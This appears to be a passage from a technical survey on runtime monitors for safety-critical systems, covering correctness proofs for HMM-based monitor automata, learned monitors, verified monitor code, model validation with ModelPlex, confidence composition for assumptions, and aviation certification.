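The partial monitor loses no verdicts compared with an ordinary monitor for the same requirement, because the ordinary one would have stayed undecided for ever. It may save little computation, since an automaton needs only one look-up per reading, but it also frees the memory that holds the table. Fischer's approach instead uses more memory and gives a provisional verdict with a confidence score.

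The rover's operators still lose the check on inspections once the monitor gives up, so they would get no alarm if the rover stopped visiting the tanks. A time limit of the kind Wilcox suggested, such as one inspection every ten minutes, would detect this with a single timer, so engineers should consider adding such a limit before they accept a partial monitor. If they do accept one, the system has to treat "give up" as a loss of protection, because a switch that responds only to "violated" would leave the primary controller in charge as if the monitor were still working.

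## Proving that a monitor raises the right alarms

A finite automaton needs only one table look-up per reading, but the table doesn't show why the automaton's verdicts are right. A single wrong entry could stop it from raising an alarm on a dangerous trace. Van der Maas and Junges therefore check the whole automaton against an HMM at the design stage, for every trace up to a chosen length, which this section calls the "horizon".

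### What the proof has to establish

A correct automaton has no missed or false alarms up to the horizon. It may give either verdict on inconclusive traces, traces the HMM cannot produce, and traces longer than the horizon.

On the icy road, a dry stretch never follows another dry stretch, so only four traces of up to three readings are possible. The table compares the verdicts required at a threshold of 0.25 with those of the automaton that raises an alarm after two "icy" readings in a row.

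| Trace | Trace risk | Required verdict | Automaton's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| dry | 0 | No alarm | No alarm |
| dry, icy | 0.10 | No alarm | No alarm |
| dry, icy, dry | 0 | No alarm | No alarm |
| dry, icy, icy | 0.59 | Alarm | Alarm |

The automaton is therefore correct for a horizon of 3. In this example, the proof extends to every horizon. A "dry" reading shows exactly where the car is, so the risk depends only on the number of "icy" readings since the last "dry" one. The risk is 0.10 after one "icy" reading, 0.59 after two, and rises with each further one.

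Few systems allow such a short argument. A correct automaton always exists for a limited horizon, because it could have a separate state for each of the finitely many traces. But with 32 possible readings and a horizon of 10, it might need 10¹⁵ states. Engineers need a much smaller automaton and a proof that it gives the right verdicts.

### Why the check is hard

Given a misclassified trace, an engineer can easily confirm that an automaton is wrong by running the automaton to get its verdict and the forward filter to calculate the risk, both of which take polynomial time. Finding such a trace is hard. Van der Maas and Junges prove that deciding whether a monitor is correct is coNP-complete, so deciding whether a misclassified trace exists is NP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time.

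The proof turns a logical formula into an HMM. Take the formula "(x or y) and (not x or z)", which has two clauses. The HMM first picks one clause at random, and this choice stays hidden. It then sets each variable to true or false with equal probability and outputs the values as readings, such as "true, false, true". If these values satisfy the hidden clause, the run ends in a dangerous state.

The trace shows the variables' values but gives no information about which clause the HMM picked, so the trace risk is the share of clauses that the values satisfy. For "true, false, true" both clauses hold, so the risk is 1. For "true, false, false" only the first holds, so the risk is 1/2.

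With both thresholds at 0.75, a monitor that never raises an alarm misses one exactly when some trace has a risk of 1, which means that some choice of values satisfies the whole formula. A fast method for checking monitors could therefore also quickly decide whether a formula can be satisfied, which is the best-known NP-complete problem. The HMM stays fairly small, with about six states for each combination of a clause and a variable. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs roughly 240,000 states, but its HMM can produce 2¹⁰⁰ different complete traces.

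Even an approximate answer is hard to compute. If every clause contains three different variables, random values satisfy 7/8 of the clauses on average. Håstad proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a noticeably larger share, even for formulas that can be satisfied completely. It is therefore hard to tell whether the most dangerous trace of a corresponding HMM has a risk of 1 or just above 7/8.

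These results rule out a polynomial-time method that works for every monitor, unless P = NP, but they do not imply that the check needs exponential time. That conclusion would have had support from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which deciding whether a formula with three-variable clauses can be satisfied takes exponential time. But in October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, described in Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Neither refutation by itself provides a practical way to check monitors. A running time that grows more slowly than any exponential can still be far too long, and translating a monitor check into a formula may make the problem much larger.

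### Turning the check into a search

Van der Maas and Junges search for a misclassified trace without listing the traces one by one. For example, with both thresholds at 0.9, the icy-road monitor that never raises an alarm is correct for traces of four readings, because the highest possible risk is 61/70, or about 0.87.

The program first combines the HMM with the automaton. Each state of the combined model is a pair, such as "off the road, and the automaton is silent". To find missed alarms, the program looks only for runs that end in a pair in which the automaton is silent.

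It then unrolls the combined model up to the horizon, much as a worst-case monitor does. In the unrolled model, runs that end in a silent pair move to "danger" or "no danger" according to the state risk.

Here a policy (another name for a scheduler) chooses the next reading in every state, whereas a worst-case monitor is given the trace. If the policy chooses "icy", moves to states that produce "icy" keep their probabilities, and the remaining probability goes to a move back to the start, as in the restart construction. If it chooses "icy" at each of the first three steps, the probability of eventually reaching "danger" equals the risk of the trace "dry, icy, icy, icy".

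Finally, the policy must choose the same reading in all states at the same step. Otherwise its choices could depend on where the car is, and they would not correspond to a single trace. For example, at the second step it could choose "icy" if the car is off the road and "dry" if it is on the ice. Half the runs on the ice would then return to the start, and the other half would reach a dry stretch. There the policy could choose "dry" again, which is impossible, so these runs would also return to the start. Only runs with the car off the road would remain, so the probability of danger would be 1 and the program would report a missed alarm that does not exist.

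Badings and colleagues accepted this kind of error in their upper bounds for readings with uncertain times. Van der Maas and Junges exclude it by using PAYNT, a tool that searches for policies under such constraints. *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families* (Češka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) describes the search. The program first ignores the constraint and calculates the highest probability over all policies. If this is below the threshold, no trace can exceed it and the proof is complete. If it is not below the threshold but the best policy makes the same choice in all states at each step, the program has found a misclassified trace. Otherwise, it picks a step at which the policy's choices conflict, divides the policies into two groups that each exclude one of the conflicting choices, and repeats the calculation for each group.

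In the example, the first calculation gives 1, which is above 0.9, but the policy makes conflicting choices at the second step. The program therefore considers two groups:

| Choice at the second step | Highest probability of danger | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only "dry" | 0.10 | Below 0.9, so no missed alarm |
| Only "icy" | 0.87 | Below 0.9, so no missed alarm |

The two calculations together prove that the monitor misses no alarm on any trace of four readings. With larger models, the number of groups can grow exponentially, but the program can often rule out a huge number of traces in one calculation.

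To cover shorter traces, the policy first chooses a length. This adds only one state, because a short trace can use the later part of the unrolled model. To find false alarms, the program takes runs that end with an alarm and maximises the probability of reaching "no danger". Minimising the probability of reaching "danger" would not work, because a policy can reduce that to zero by sending every run back to the start forever.

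### Learning a monitor that passes the check

The check can also help build a monitor. Van der Maas and Junges use L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning an automaton from two kinds of question. The first, a membership query, is whether the automaton should raise an alarm on a given trace, and the forward filter provides the answer. The second, an equivalence query, is whether a proposed automaton is correct. If it isn't, the verification program returns a misclassified trace, called a counterexample, which L* uses to improve the automaton.

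The learner L* assigns two traces to the same automaton state if they require the same verdict after every continuation tried so far. It separates them when a counterexample shows that they differ.

We can follow the algorithm by hand on the icy road, with a threshold of 0.25 and a horizon of 3. The first membership queries cover the empty trace, "dry" and "icy", none of which needs an alarm. The learner therefore proposes a one-state automaton that never raises an alarm. The equivalence query returns the counterexample "dry, icy, icy", which has a risk of 0.59. Further membership queries show that one more "icy" reading requires an alarm after "dry, icy" but not after "dry". The learner then proposes a four-state automaton, which passes the check.

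This automaton is worse than the three-state one, although both are correct for a horizon of 3. It raises an alarm after "dry, icy, icy", but if the next reading is also "icy", it returns to its first state and the alarm stops, even though the risk has risen to 0.87. This happens because van der Maas and Junges have the membership queries classify every trace beyond the horizon as safe. L* needs a definite verdict for those traces and can't accept "either verdict" as an answer. An engineer therefore must not keep such a monitor running past its horizon. Resetting it to its first state would help only if the system had also returned to the HMM's starting state.

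The same restriction affects traces whose risk lies between the safe and unsafe thresholds. The membership queries use a single learning threshold, which must lie between these two. The equivalence query uses the safe and unsafe thresholds themselves, so it accepts any correct automaton and learning can stop earlier.

Instead of using an equivalence query, one can sample traces from the HMM and compare the automaton's verdicts with the filter's. This takes less computation but can miss rare traces. A trace with a probability of one in a million has only about a 10% chance of appearing among 100,000 samples. Junges, Seshia and Torfah, in *Active Learning of Runtime Monitors Under Uncertainty*, had already applied active learning to monitors for systems modelled as MDPs. According to van der Maas and Junges, that work relied on tests of this kind and learned decision trees, so its guarantees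 were much weaker.

Tests are still useful early on, when the automaton makes so many mistakes that a few samples will reveal one. Van der Maas and Junges therefore run up to 200 tests before each proof attempt.

### What the experiments showed

Their prototype, ToVer, ran on a single processor thread with 15 gibibytes of memory. The models included snakes and ladders and small versions of the airport, refuelling and evasion models that Junges and colleagues had used for worst-case monitoring. The table shows how long it took to prove that learned monitors had no missed alarms, or no false alarms, at a threshold of 0.3.

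| Model | Horizon | HMM states | Possible readings | Automaton states | No missed alarms | No false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuel | 10 | 132 | 72 | 31 | 6 s | 6 s |
| Evade | 9 | 385 | 325 | 288 | 80 s | 79 s |
| AirportA-7 | 10 | 128 | 32 | 394 | 1,257 s | 470 s |
| Snakes and ladders | 16 | 101 | 4 | 489 | 1,439 s | 4,854 s |

Checking a 257-state monitor for false alarms on another model took 4,930 seconds. PAYNT's search usually took nearly all the time, but in the evasion model, which has many possible readings, building the combined model took longer.

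Finding a mistake was often much faster than proving that none existed. An early airport monitor with 23 states had passed a limited set of tests, but in two seconds ToVer found a missed alarm with a risk of 0.32. Finding the worst missed alarm took 361 seconds. The monitor had raised no alarm on a trace with a risk of 1.00, which means the dangerous event was practically certain to follow.

A longer horizon greatly increased the running time. For a three-state version of the icy road, checking for false alarms took less than a second with a horizon of 10 and 1,246 seconds with a horizon of 25, though the automaton had only two states in both cases.

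Van der Maas and Junges report proofs that cover up to 10²² traces, and conclude that checking traces one by one would not be feasible. But these counts are too high. The 10²² figure is for the refuelling model, where 72 possible readings and a horizon of 10 allow at most about 4 × 10¹⁸ sequences. For the icy road with a horizon of 25, they list 10¹¹ traces, but two possible readings allow only about 67 million sequences. If this benchmark has the same transitions as the toy example, only 196,417 of them can occur. A simple program could extend these traces one reading at a time, update the belief and compare the verdicts, probably within seconds.

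The 1,246 seconds therefore reflect the search method more than the difficulty of the problem. Listing only the possible traces might also be practical for some larger models. The airport model in the table averages 3.4 transitions per state. If every state had about that many, the model would have fewer than 100,000 histories of ten states, each producing a single trace. The true number may be much higher if the transitions are unevenly distributed. The published results do not compare the search with this simpler method.

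The comparison with learning from tests alone is more convincing. With up to 100,000 sampled traces per equivalence query, that method produced a monitor that missed alarms in 6 of 38 benchmarks, though none of its monitors raised false alarms. ToVer's monitors were always correct and, in most cases, at least 1.5 times smaller. Neither method was clearly faster.

Van der Maas and Junges also tried a safe threshold of 0.1 and an unsafe threshold of 0.35, with a learning threshold of 0.3. (Their experiment section swaps the names of the first two values.) This gap made the monitors 2 to 5 times smaller than a single threshold of 0.3 did. On the icy-road, evasion and airport models, it also made learning faster than with tests alone, sometimes by orders of magnitude. Separate thresholds are therefore well worth using where the application can tolerate some inconclusive traces. With these values,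 the monitor may raise no alarm at a risk of 0.34 or raise one at a risk of 0.11.

### Does the automaton save resources?

These results only partly support the claim that an automaton needs fewer resources to run than a filter. With two bytes per entry, the table for the 394-state airport monitor takes up 25 KB. The underlying HMM has 128 states and 440 transitions, so a filter would need less than 4 KB for its transitions and beliefs, by the same rough calculation as for the microcontroller. For the evasion model, the automaton needs 187 KB and the filter about 12 KB. Only the refuelling monitor is smaller than its filter, at 4.5 KB against 12 KB.

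A filter also calculates the trace risk exactly, apart from rounding errors, for traces of any length, so comparing its output with a threshold gives the right verdict without a horizon. For models this small, a filter may be the better choice if the hardware can do a few thousand arithmetic operations per reading. The automaton is still faster, and it does no arithmetic whose rounding could change a verdict near the threshold.

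The verification method may be more useful than the learned monitors. It can check any automaton, including a rule an engineer wrote by hand, such as "raise an alarm after two icy readings in a row". Certification staff can understand such a rule far more easily than a table with 12,608 entries, and the check would either confirm the rule or return a trace on which it fails.

### Faster checks in 2026

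The restart construction slows the search down because it adds loops to the model. Češka and colleagues removed these loops. Their method doesn't calculate the risk but only determines whether it exceeds the threshold λ, by testing whether

Pr(danger and trace) − λ · Pr(trace) > 0

On the icy road, the probability of getting the readings "dry, icy, icy" and being off the road is 0.325, and the probability of getting these readings is 0.55. With λ = 0.25, the difference is 0.325 − 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.1875, which is positive, so the trace is unsafe.

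The program can treat this difference as an average score. A run that fits the trace scores 1 − λ if it ends in danger and −λ if it doesn't, and all other runs score 0. An unrolled model has no loops, so the program can find the highest average score over all policies in a single backward pass, which takes time proportional to the size of the model.

Češka and colleagues tested this method on two monitor checks for missed alarms. With exact arithmetic, it reduced the time from 631 to 204 seconds on one airport model and from 361 to 39 seconds on the other. With ordinary floating-point arithmetic, it took 58 and 21 seconds, while the restart construction did not finish either check within 15 minutes.

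The older construction could also give wrong results. On a broader set of 318 benchmarks, many chosen because they were difficult, floating-point calculations with restarts gave a wrong probability in 171 cases. Češka and colleagues counted a result as wrong if its relative error exceeded 0.1%, and some errors were far larger. The best version of the new method had no wrong results. Van der Maas and Junges had avoided such errors by using exact arithmetic, but the finding matters for a worst-case monitor that uses an approximate algorithm to save time.

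Worst-case monitors also benefit from the change. On four models from the earlier experiments of Junges and colleagues, with ten traces of 250 readings each, the average time to evaluate a trace fell by a factor of 12 to 52. For a large airport model, it fell from 21.7 to 0.42 seconds. Part of this improvement came from better preprocessing in the model checker, which by itself reduced the time to 6.71 seconds.

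### All traces or the average

Van der Maas and Junges define a monitor as incorrect if it misclassifies even one trace, however unlikely. This is a natural standard for a safety proof, because a monitor with a low average error rate may still always fail in one situation. But the definition does not distinguish a monitor that misses one trace in a billion runs from one that misses every danger.

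In *Formal Quality Measures for Predictors in Markov Decision Processes*, Baier, Klüppelholz and colleagues instead measure how well a predictor does on average. They adapt measures such as precision and recall to MDPs and average them over the policies that could settle the open choices. This average gives no guarantee for the worst driver of a maintenance vehicle, but it can be used to rank two imperfect monitors that a correctness check would both reject.

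The icy road example shows why an engineer might want both kinds of measure. At the third reading, the correct monitor raises an alarm in every run in which the car is off the road, so its recall is 100%. Its precision is only 59%, because the car is still on the ice in the other 41% of alarms. At the second reading, its recall is zero, because it raises no alarm although the car has left the road in one run out of ten. The same proof of correctness applies at both readings, and it shows that the monitor applies the threshold properly, but not that the sensor is good enough for the job.

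A guarantee can also cover only one kind of error. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) concerns functions that resemble the barrier functions of Feng and colleagues and must fall in average value as the system runs. The monitor samples the running system to detect whether this condition fails. The paper proves that the monitor's false-alarm rate stays below a chosen limit over all sampling times together, but it uses experiments to assess how well the monitor detects real failures. The limit on false alarms may matter more for a backup controller that must not interfere without cause, but it would not satisfy an engineer who worries mainly about missed dangers.

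### What the proofs do not cover

The proofs hold for one known HMM and do not cover a system with different probabilities. Skurka and colleagues allow for a set of HMMs, but their monitor calculates the highest risk at runtime instead of producing a verified automaton. Combining the two approaches would require a search over both traces and probabilities. Češka and colleagues name models with probability intervals as future work.

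The models must also have a finite number of states, and so far that number has had to be small. The largest HMM in the table above has 385 states. Junges and colleagues monitored an airport model with 20,910 states, but without a proof about all traces. Dividing continuous positions and speeds into ranges will often produce more than a few hundred states.

The short horizon is probably the most serious restriction. If a vehicle's sensor delivers ten readings a second and each is one step of the model, a horizon of 10 covers one second of driving. Longer steps would cover more time but give the monitor fewer chances to react. Van der Maas and Junges list three topics for future work: proofs for very long or unlimited traces, search methods designed for this problem, and learning algorithms that can use inconclusive traces.

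## Checking the monitor's code and assumptions

The proofs of van der Maas and Junges compare an automaton with an HMM, but a vehicle runs a program in surroundings that may differ from the HMM. On the icy road, the proof would not reveal if a programmer had mistyped an entry in the automaton's table, or if the road was icier than the model assumes. It also would not reveal if the designer had set the alarm threshold at a risk of 0.25 when the passengers wanted 0.05.

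Engineers therefore need three separate checks. First, they verify that the code does what the specification requires, which they can prove before deployment. Second, they validate the model, which they can do only by comparing it with measurements of the world. Third, they validate the specification, which requires people to judge whether it captures what they need.

### Proving that the code matches the specification

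A small automaton is easy to program correctly, but a specification with arithmetic and references to earlier readings is harder to implement correctly. *Verified Rust Monitors for Lola Specifications* (Finkbeiner, Oswald and colleagues, 2020) presents a compiler that translates Lola, the simpler relative of RTLola, into Rust. The compiler adds annotations to the Rust program so that Viper, a set of automatic proof tools, can check it.

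In one example, the monitor raises an alarm when a drone's height is below 200 in three consecutive readings. The meaning of a Lola specification depends on the whole sequence of readings, but the program stores only a few of them. To compare the program with the specification, the compiler adds a growing record of every value, called ghost memory. Viper proves that the program's working memory agrees with the newest entries in this record when the main loop starts, and that processing each new reading preserves this agreement, so by induction they always agree. The monitor's results never depend on the ghost memory, so engineers can delete it after the proof.

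The proof covers traces of any length, whereas the automaton proofs had short horizons. It also shows that the monitor never crashes if the computer has enough memory. But it shows only that the code follows the specification, not that the specification is sensible. In the drone example, the specification treats the height before the first reading as 0, so two low readings at the start of a flight are enough to raise the alarm. Code that does this would still pass Viper's check.

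The proof took a median of 225 seconds for the drone and about 15 minutes for a specification that monitors a server's network traffic. For a third specification, which detects the phases of a drone's flight, Viper reported a division by an input that could be zero. After Finkbeiner and colleagues removed the division, four runs succeeded, two had not finished after three hours, and four crashed or reported that some conditions might not hold. They attribute these failures to the underlying solver, whose running time is unpredictable. Engineers can restart a failed proof before deployment, so a failure delays the work but does not endanger anyone.

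*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, by Scott, Perez and colleagues, describes CopilotVerifier, a similar tool for Copilot, the monitoring language used at NASA. Instead of proving the whole compiler correct, which usually takes several people many years, CopilotVerifier checks each C program after the compiler has generated it. This approach is called translation validation. The team completed the project in just under a year, mainly by building on existing tools.

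A thermostat illustrates the method. It averages the last five temperatures and switches the heating on when the average is below 18 degrees and off when it is above 21. The C program keeps the five values in an array and overwrites the oldest at each step. CopilotVerifier first checks that the specification and the program start with the same five values. It then assumes that they hold the same five values at some step, whatever those values are, and proves that they still agree one step later, whatever the next reading is. It also proves that both switch the heating at the same moments. Checking a single step required 44 small proofs, 30 of which showed that the program never reads or writes outside its array.

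While testing the tool on Copilot's own examples, the researchers found several errors in the compiler, including unsafe use of memory and incorrect C code. For example, in the C program, a function that gives the sign of a number returned 1 for zero instead of the specified 0. The developers have since fixed these errors.

NASA has flown monitors verified in this way on drones, where they warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. The evidence for the monitors' time and memory limits came from random tests and measurements, not from the proof. By default, CopilotVerifier treats floating-point operations as unknown functions, so it shows that the specification and the program apply the same operations in the same order, but not that the rounded result is close to the exact one.

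Verified monitors are still uncommon. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes most monitoring tools in use as unverified. It presents a verified detector for groups of language-model agents. The detector can find, for example, that an agent read the same item twice and got different values. In an overview of their own tools, Basin and colleagues mark only two monitors, VeriMon and Vydra, as verified.

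Schneider, Basin and colleagues proved VeriMon's algorithm correct in the proof assistant Isabelle, which then generated about 2,800 lines of code. They also used VeriMon to test two unverified monitors, MonPoly and DejaVu, by giving all three random specifications and traces and comparing the verdicts. *Formalization of a Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* reports that these tests revealed several errors in the unverified monitors. Engineers who deploy a faster unverified monitor can therefore still use a verified one to test it.

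### Checking the specification itself

Even if a monitor's code is verified, its specification could still be wrong and, for example, open a parachute during a landing. In *Monitoring with Verified Guarantees*, Baumeister, Dauer and colleagues extend Lola so that engineers can state what must always be true of the monitor's outputs and under which assumptions. A solver then checks the specification before it is compiled.

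Their example is an unmanned aircraft with three recovery manoeuvres. It brakes during a failed take-off, opens a parachute if it leaves its permitted area, and climbs for another attempt if a landing goes wrong. At most one manoeuvre may be active at a time. Braking requires a height below 1 metre, the parachute requires more than 100 metres, and the climb requires at least 10 metres, so braking can never coincide with either of the others.

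The parachute and the climb could coincide if the aircraft left its permitted area at a height of 150 metres while in landing mode. The solver can rule this out only if engineers add the assumption that the aircraft never leaves the area in that mode. Baumeister and colleagues therefore also provide a way to check such assumptions during operation. Their method found safety-critical errors, from wrong default values to faulty algorithms, in specifications based on interviews with aviation experts.

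Such a proof shows that the rules are consistent, but not that 100 metres is the right minimum height for a parachute. Recorded runs can provide some evidence on this. Schwenger recommends that developers mark the points in a recording where they expect an alarm, then compare these marks with the monitor's output. A difference may mean that the specification contains an error or that two people understood the requirement differently. The method finds only errors that affect the recorded situations, and there are often no recordings of dangerous situations.

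### Checking the model during operation

A safety proof for a vehicle depends on a model of how the vehicle moves. ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer, turns such a model into conditions that a monitor can check while the vehicle operates. The safety proof establishes a statement of the form

A → [α*] S

which means that if condition A holds at the start, then every run of the model α, repeated any number of times, satisfies the safety condition S. The monitor instead checks whether at least one run of the model leads from the previous readings to the new ones. If no run does, the real system has departed from the model, the safety proof no longer applies, and a fallback controller takes over. ModelPlex derives an arithmetic formula for this check at the design stage and proves that the formula is right.

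The car approaching a wall shows why this is useful. Suppose it is 8 units from the wall at a speed of 3.9 and brakes fully for one cycle of 0.1 time units. In the model, the speed falls to 3.8. If the monitor reads 3.85, the brakes are working at half strength. The car still satisfies the formula v² ≤ 2d, but that formula assumes full braking. At half strength, the car needs about 14.8 units to stop, and the wall is only 7.6 away.

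The monitor detects this departure at the first opportunity, but too late to prevent a crash. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, distinguish departures by the controller from departures in the physics. If the controller proposes a command that the model does not allow, the switch can discard it before it takes effect, and the fallback keeps the system safe. The monitor can detect a departure in the physics only after it has happened. The paper's guarantee for this case assumes that the fallback acts from the last state before the departure and that the machine then follows the model. The car meets neither condition, because the fallback starts after the departure and uses the same weak brakes.

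Designers can reduce the problem by allowing for imperfect actuators in the proof. Mitsch and Platzer let the actual effect of a command differ from the intended one by up to Δ. The monitor cannot observe the actual effect, so it checks whether any effect within this range is consistent with the readings. If Δ is 0.2, full braking may have a strength of only 0.8. The safe set shrinks to v² ≤ 1.6d, and the highest safe speed at a distance of 8 falls from 4 to about 3.6. Speeds between 3.78 and 3.82 after one cycle then agree with the model, but 3.85 still raises an alarm.

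Sensor errors require a similar change. If a reading can differ from the true value by up to Δ, the monitor checks whether some value within Δ of the old reading could have led to some value within Δ of the new one. Passing this check shows only that a harmless explanation exists. The design-stage proof must therefore show that the controller's command is safe for every value within Δ of the reading.

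Comparing only successive readings can miss a gradual drift. Suppose another aircraft's speed is constant and the sensor's error is at most 0.1, so two successive readings can differ by up to 0.2. The readings 0.55, 0.62 and 0.77 pass this check, but no constant speed fits all three, because the first two place the true speed between 0.52 and 0.65 and the third places it at 0.67 or above. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add an estimate that carries the limits on the true speed forward from one reading to the next, much as a set estimate does.

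They generated monitors for a flight example and for models of a water tank, a train, road traffic and a robot. An existing tool, VeriPhy, can translate such monitors into verified machine code, which would extend the proof from the model to the program. All the guarantees assume that sensor errors stay within the stated limit, so a faulty sensor could make a departure from the model look like normal behaviour.

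### Estimating confidence in each assumption

ModelPlex checks whether the readings are possible, but some assumptions require a probability. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, a position paper by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, uses the example of an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline and avoids obstacles. A proof of the vehicle's safety assumes, among other things, that it moves as modelled and that its sonar software measures distances accurately. The researchers propose a monitor for each assumption and a logical formula that combines the results.

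The formula matters because not every assumption is always relevant. If the software reports an obstacle, the report may be false, but the software cannot be missing an obstacle. If it reports none, it may have missed one. The explanation in the text is correct, but the printed formula swaps the two assumptions. A monitor built from this formula, even if compiled with a verified compiler, would ignore the possibility of a missed obstacle exactly when the software reports none.

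In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) tested the approach on a simpler version without obstacles. A neural network steered the simulated vehicle, which had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from the pipe for the next 30 seconds. Design-time verification had shown that the vehicle would do so if two assumptions held.

One assumption was that the vehicle's position and heading were in the set for which verification had succeeded. The state monitor checked this with a particle filter, which tracks many possible states and weights them by how well they fit the readings. The monitor's confidence was the share of the weight inside the verified set. The other assumption was that the latest four observations agreed with the model of the vehicle and its sensors. The model monitor checked this by searching for model parameters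 that would explain those observations.

The researchers adjusted each monitor on recorded data so that an assumption given 80% confidence, for example, would hold about 80% of the time. The simplest way to combine the two monitors' confidences is to multiply them, which is correct if the assumptions are independent. Confidences of 90% and 80% then give 72%. The system is safe whenever both assumptions hold, so any bound on how much the combined confidence overstates the chance that both hold also applies to the chance of safety.

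The data came from 194 simulated runs in which the vehicle headed towards the pipe and had to turn sharply. In about a third of them, a fin was meant to stick and limit the turn. When an assumption failed, the vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time, so the assumptions mattered for safety. The table shows how well each method predicted safety, averaged over 20 random splits of the data into tuning and testing halves. Discrimination is the chance that a safe moment receives a higher confidence than an unsafe one, so guessing would score 0.5. Overconfidence is the most by which confidence exceeded the actual frequency of safety in any of ten confidence ranges.

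| Method | Discrimination | Average error | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Model monitor alone | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Product | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Weighted average | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Square of the product | 0.82 | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Logistic regression | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Bayesian update | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

The product was less overconfident than the state monitor alone, but otherwise only slightly better. The Bayesian update separated safe from unsafe moments best, but it needs data that record both monitors and both assumptions together. It also accumulates evidence over time, which may explain part of its advantage. Squaring the product removed the overconfidence but more than doubled the average error, so the monitor would raise more needless alarms.

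Tuning the individual monitors to be more cautious had a similar effect for the underwater vehicle, but it hardly reduced the product's overconfidence in a second study, which simulated a car that had to climb a hill. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such estimates as an early warning, not as the final judgment of safety.

### When the monitor and the controller fail together

A monitor adds little protection if it fails for the same reason as the controller. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a controller fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one in 100 of these failures. If the two fail independently, one dangerous failure goes undetected in 100,000 hours. But if one controller failure in ten comes from a shared sensor that also blinds the monitor, the monitor misses about 11% of failures, or one in roughly 9,200 hours. Even if it caught every other failure,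 it would still miss one in 10,000 hours.

Blurred sonar images can make the underwater vehicle's software miss obstacles, report false ones and measure meaningless distances, all at once. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring all the assumptions about one component together.

Assuming independence can make the estimated probability of safety too low or too high, depending on how the formula combines the assumptions. Suppose two assumptions each hold with probability 0.9 and always fail together. If safety needs both, the true probability is 0.9 but independence gives 0.81, which is too low and therefore cautious. If safety needs only one, as with two redundant sensors, the true probability is still 0.9 but independence gives 0.99, which is too high. The 2021 paper describes its independence assumption as conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of failure, but when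 two assumptions must both hold, this calculation shows that a shared cause can make the estimate conservative.

A shared training set can cause the same problem. If engineers train a controller and a predictive monitor in a simulator without fog, both may fail in fog, and a calibration set from that simulator will not reveal the failure. The comparison of VeriMon with MonPoly had a similar limitation because VeriMon uses MonPoly's parser. If the parser interpreted a specification incorrectly, both tools would check the same wrong requirement and their results would match.

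A wrong assumption can also affect every part of the system at once. In the braking example, the safe set and the backup both assume full-strength brakes. A separate brake test before the car speeds up would help, but a second computer running the same formula would not, because it would rely on the same assumption. Engineers therefore need to check that sensors, data and assumptions are independent, as well as the hardware that runs the monitor.

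### Who monitors the monitor?

If a controller needs a monitor because the controller may be wrong, the monitor seems to need one too, and so on without end. Finkbeiner and colleagues raise this objection by asking "Quis custodiet ipsos custodes?" ("Who will guard the guards themselves?"). The usual reply is that each layer can be simpler than the one it checks, until the part people have to trust is small enough to examine thoroughly.

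This reply is fairly strong for code, because only about 130 lines of unverified code connect VeriMon's proved algorithm to its parser, and a person can read that many. But users must also trust the parser and the tools that generate and compile the code. CopilotVerifier relies on the C compiler Clang, a model of the compiler's intermediate language and a translation of Copilot's rules into logic. It also assumes that the functions that respond to an alarm never overwrite the monitor's memory.

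These tools are much larger than a typical monitor, but many people use them for other purposes, so their errors are more likely to be found. A faulty proof tool does harm only if it misses an error in the monitor. A faulty compiler is more dangerous, because it can introduce an error into a correct program. CopilotVerifier checks code that Clang has compiled without optimisation, but the version on the vehicle may be optimised. Scott and colleagues plan to reconsider CompCert, a C compiler with its own correctness proof, which did not support many of their users' processors when they first tried it.

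The reply is weaker for assumptions about the world, because no short program can establish that sonar will work in murky water. Monitoring an assumption also introduces new ones. The underwater vehicle's state monitor tracks the vehicle's position using a model of its motion, and the model monitor exists because that model may be wrong, for example if a fin sticks. The state monitor's confidence may then be misleading. Ruchkin and colleagues name monitors for the assumptions of other monitors as a long-term goal, but these would continue the regress.

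Another layer of checking is worthwhile if its assumptions are easier to test than the ones it replaces. For example, engineers can measure a sensor's largest error in a laboratory far more easily than they can test a neural network in all traffic conditions. The final layer's assumptions then rest on direct measurements and human judgement rather than proof.

### Aviation standards and certification

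ASTM F3269-21 is an industry standard for unmanned aircraft that contain complex functions, such as a neural network. Baumeister and colleagues describe its architecture as similar to Simplex, except that the monitor can switch to a different recovery function in each phase of flight. The standard also separates assured data from unassured data and includes components that prepare the data.

Certification then depends on the monitor, the switch and the recovery functions rather than on full verification of the complex function. Separating the monitor's data from the complex function's helps prevent common failures, because a monitor using the same unassured data could be wrong whenever the function was.

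DO-333 gives official guidance on using formal methods in aircraft certification, but Scott and colleagues find few examples of successful use in safety-critical practice. One obstacle is that auditors have to understand and accept the evidence, and a solver's formulas are very hard to read. CopilotVerifier can print each proof step with a plain description, such as that a stored value equals the corresponding value in the specification. Engineers can arrange these steps in a diagram that leads from the overall safety claim down to the individual proofs. Scott and colleagues still have to work with auditors to find out which form of this evidence the auditors will accept.
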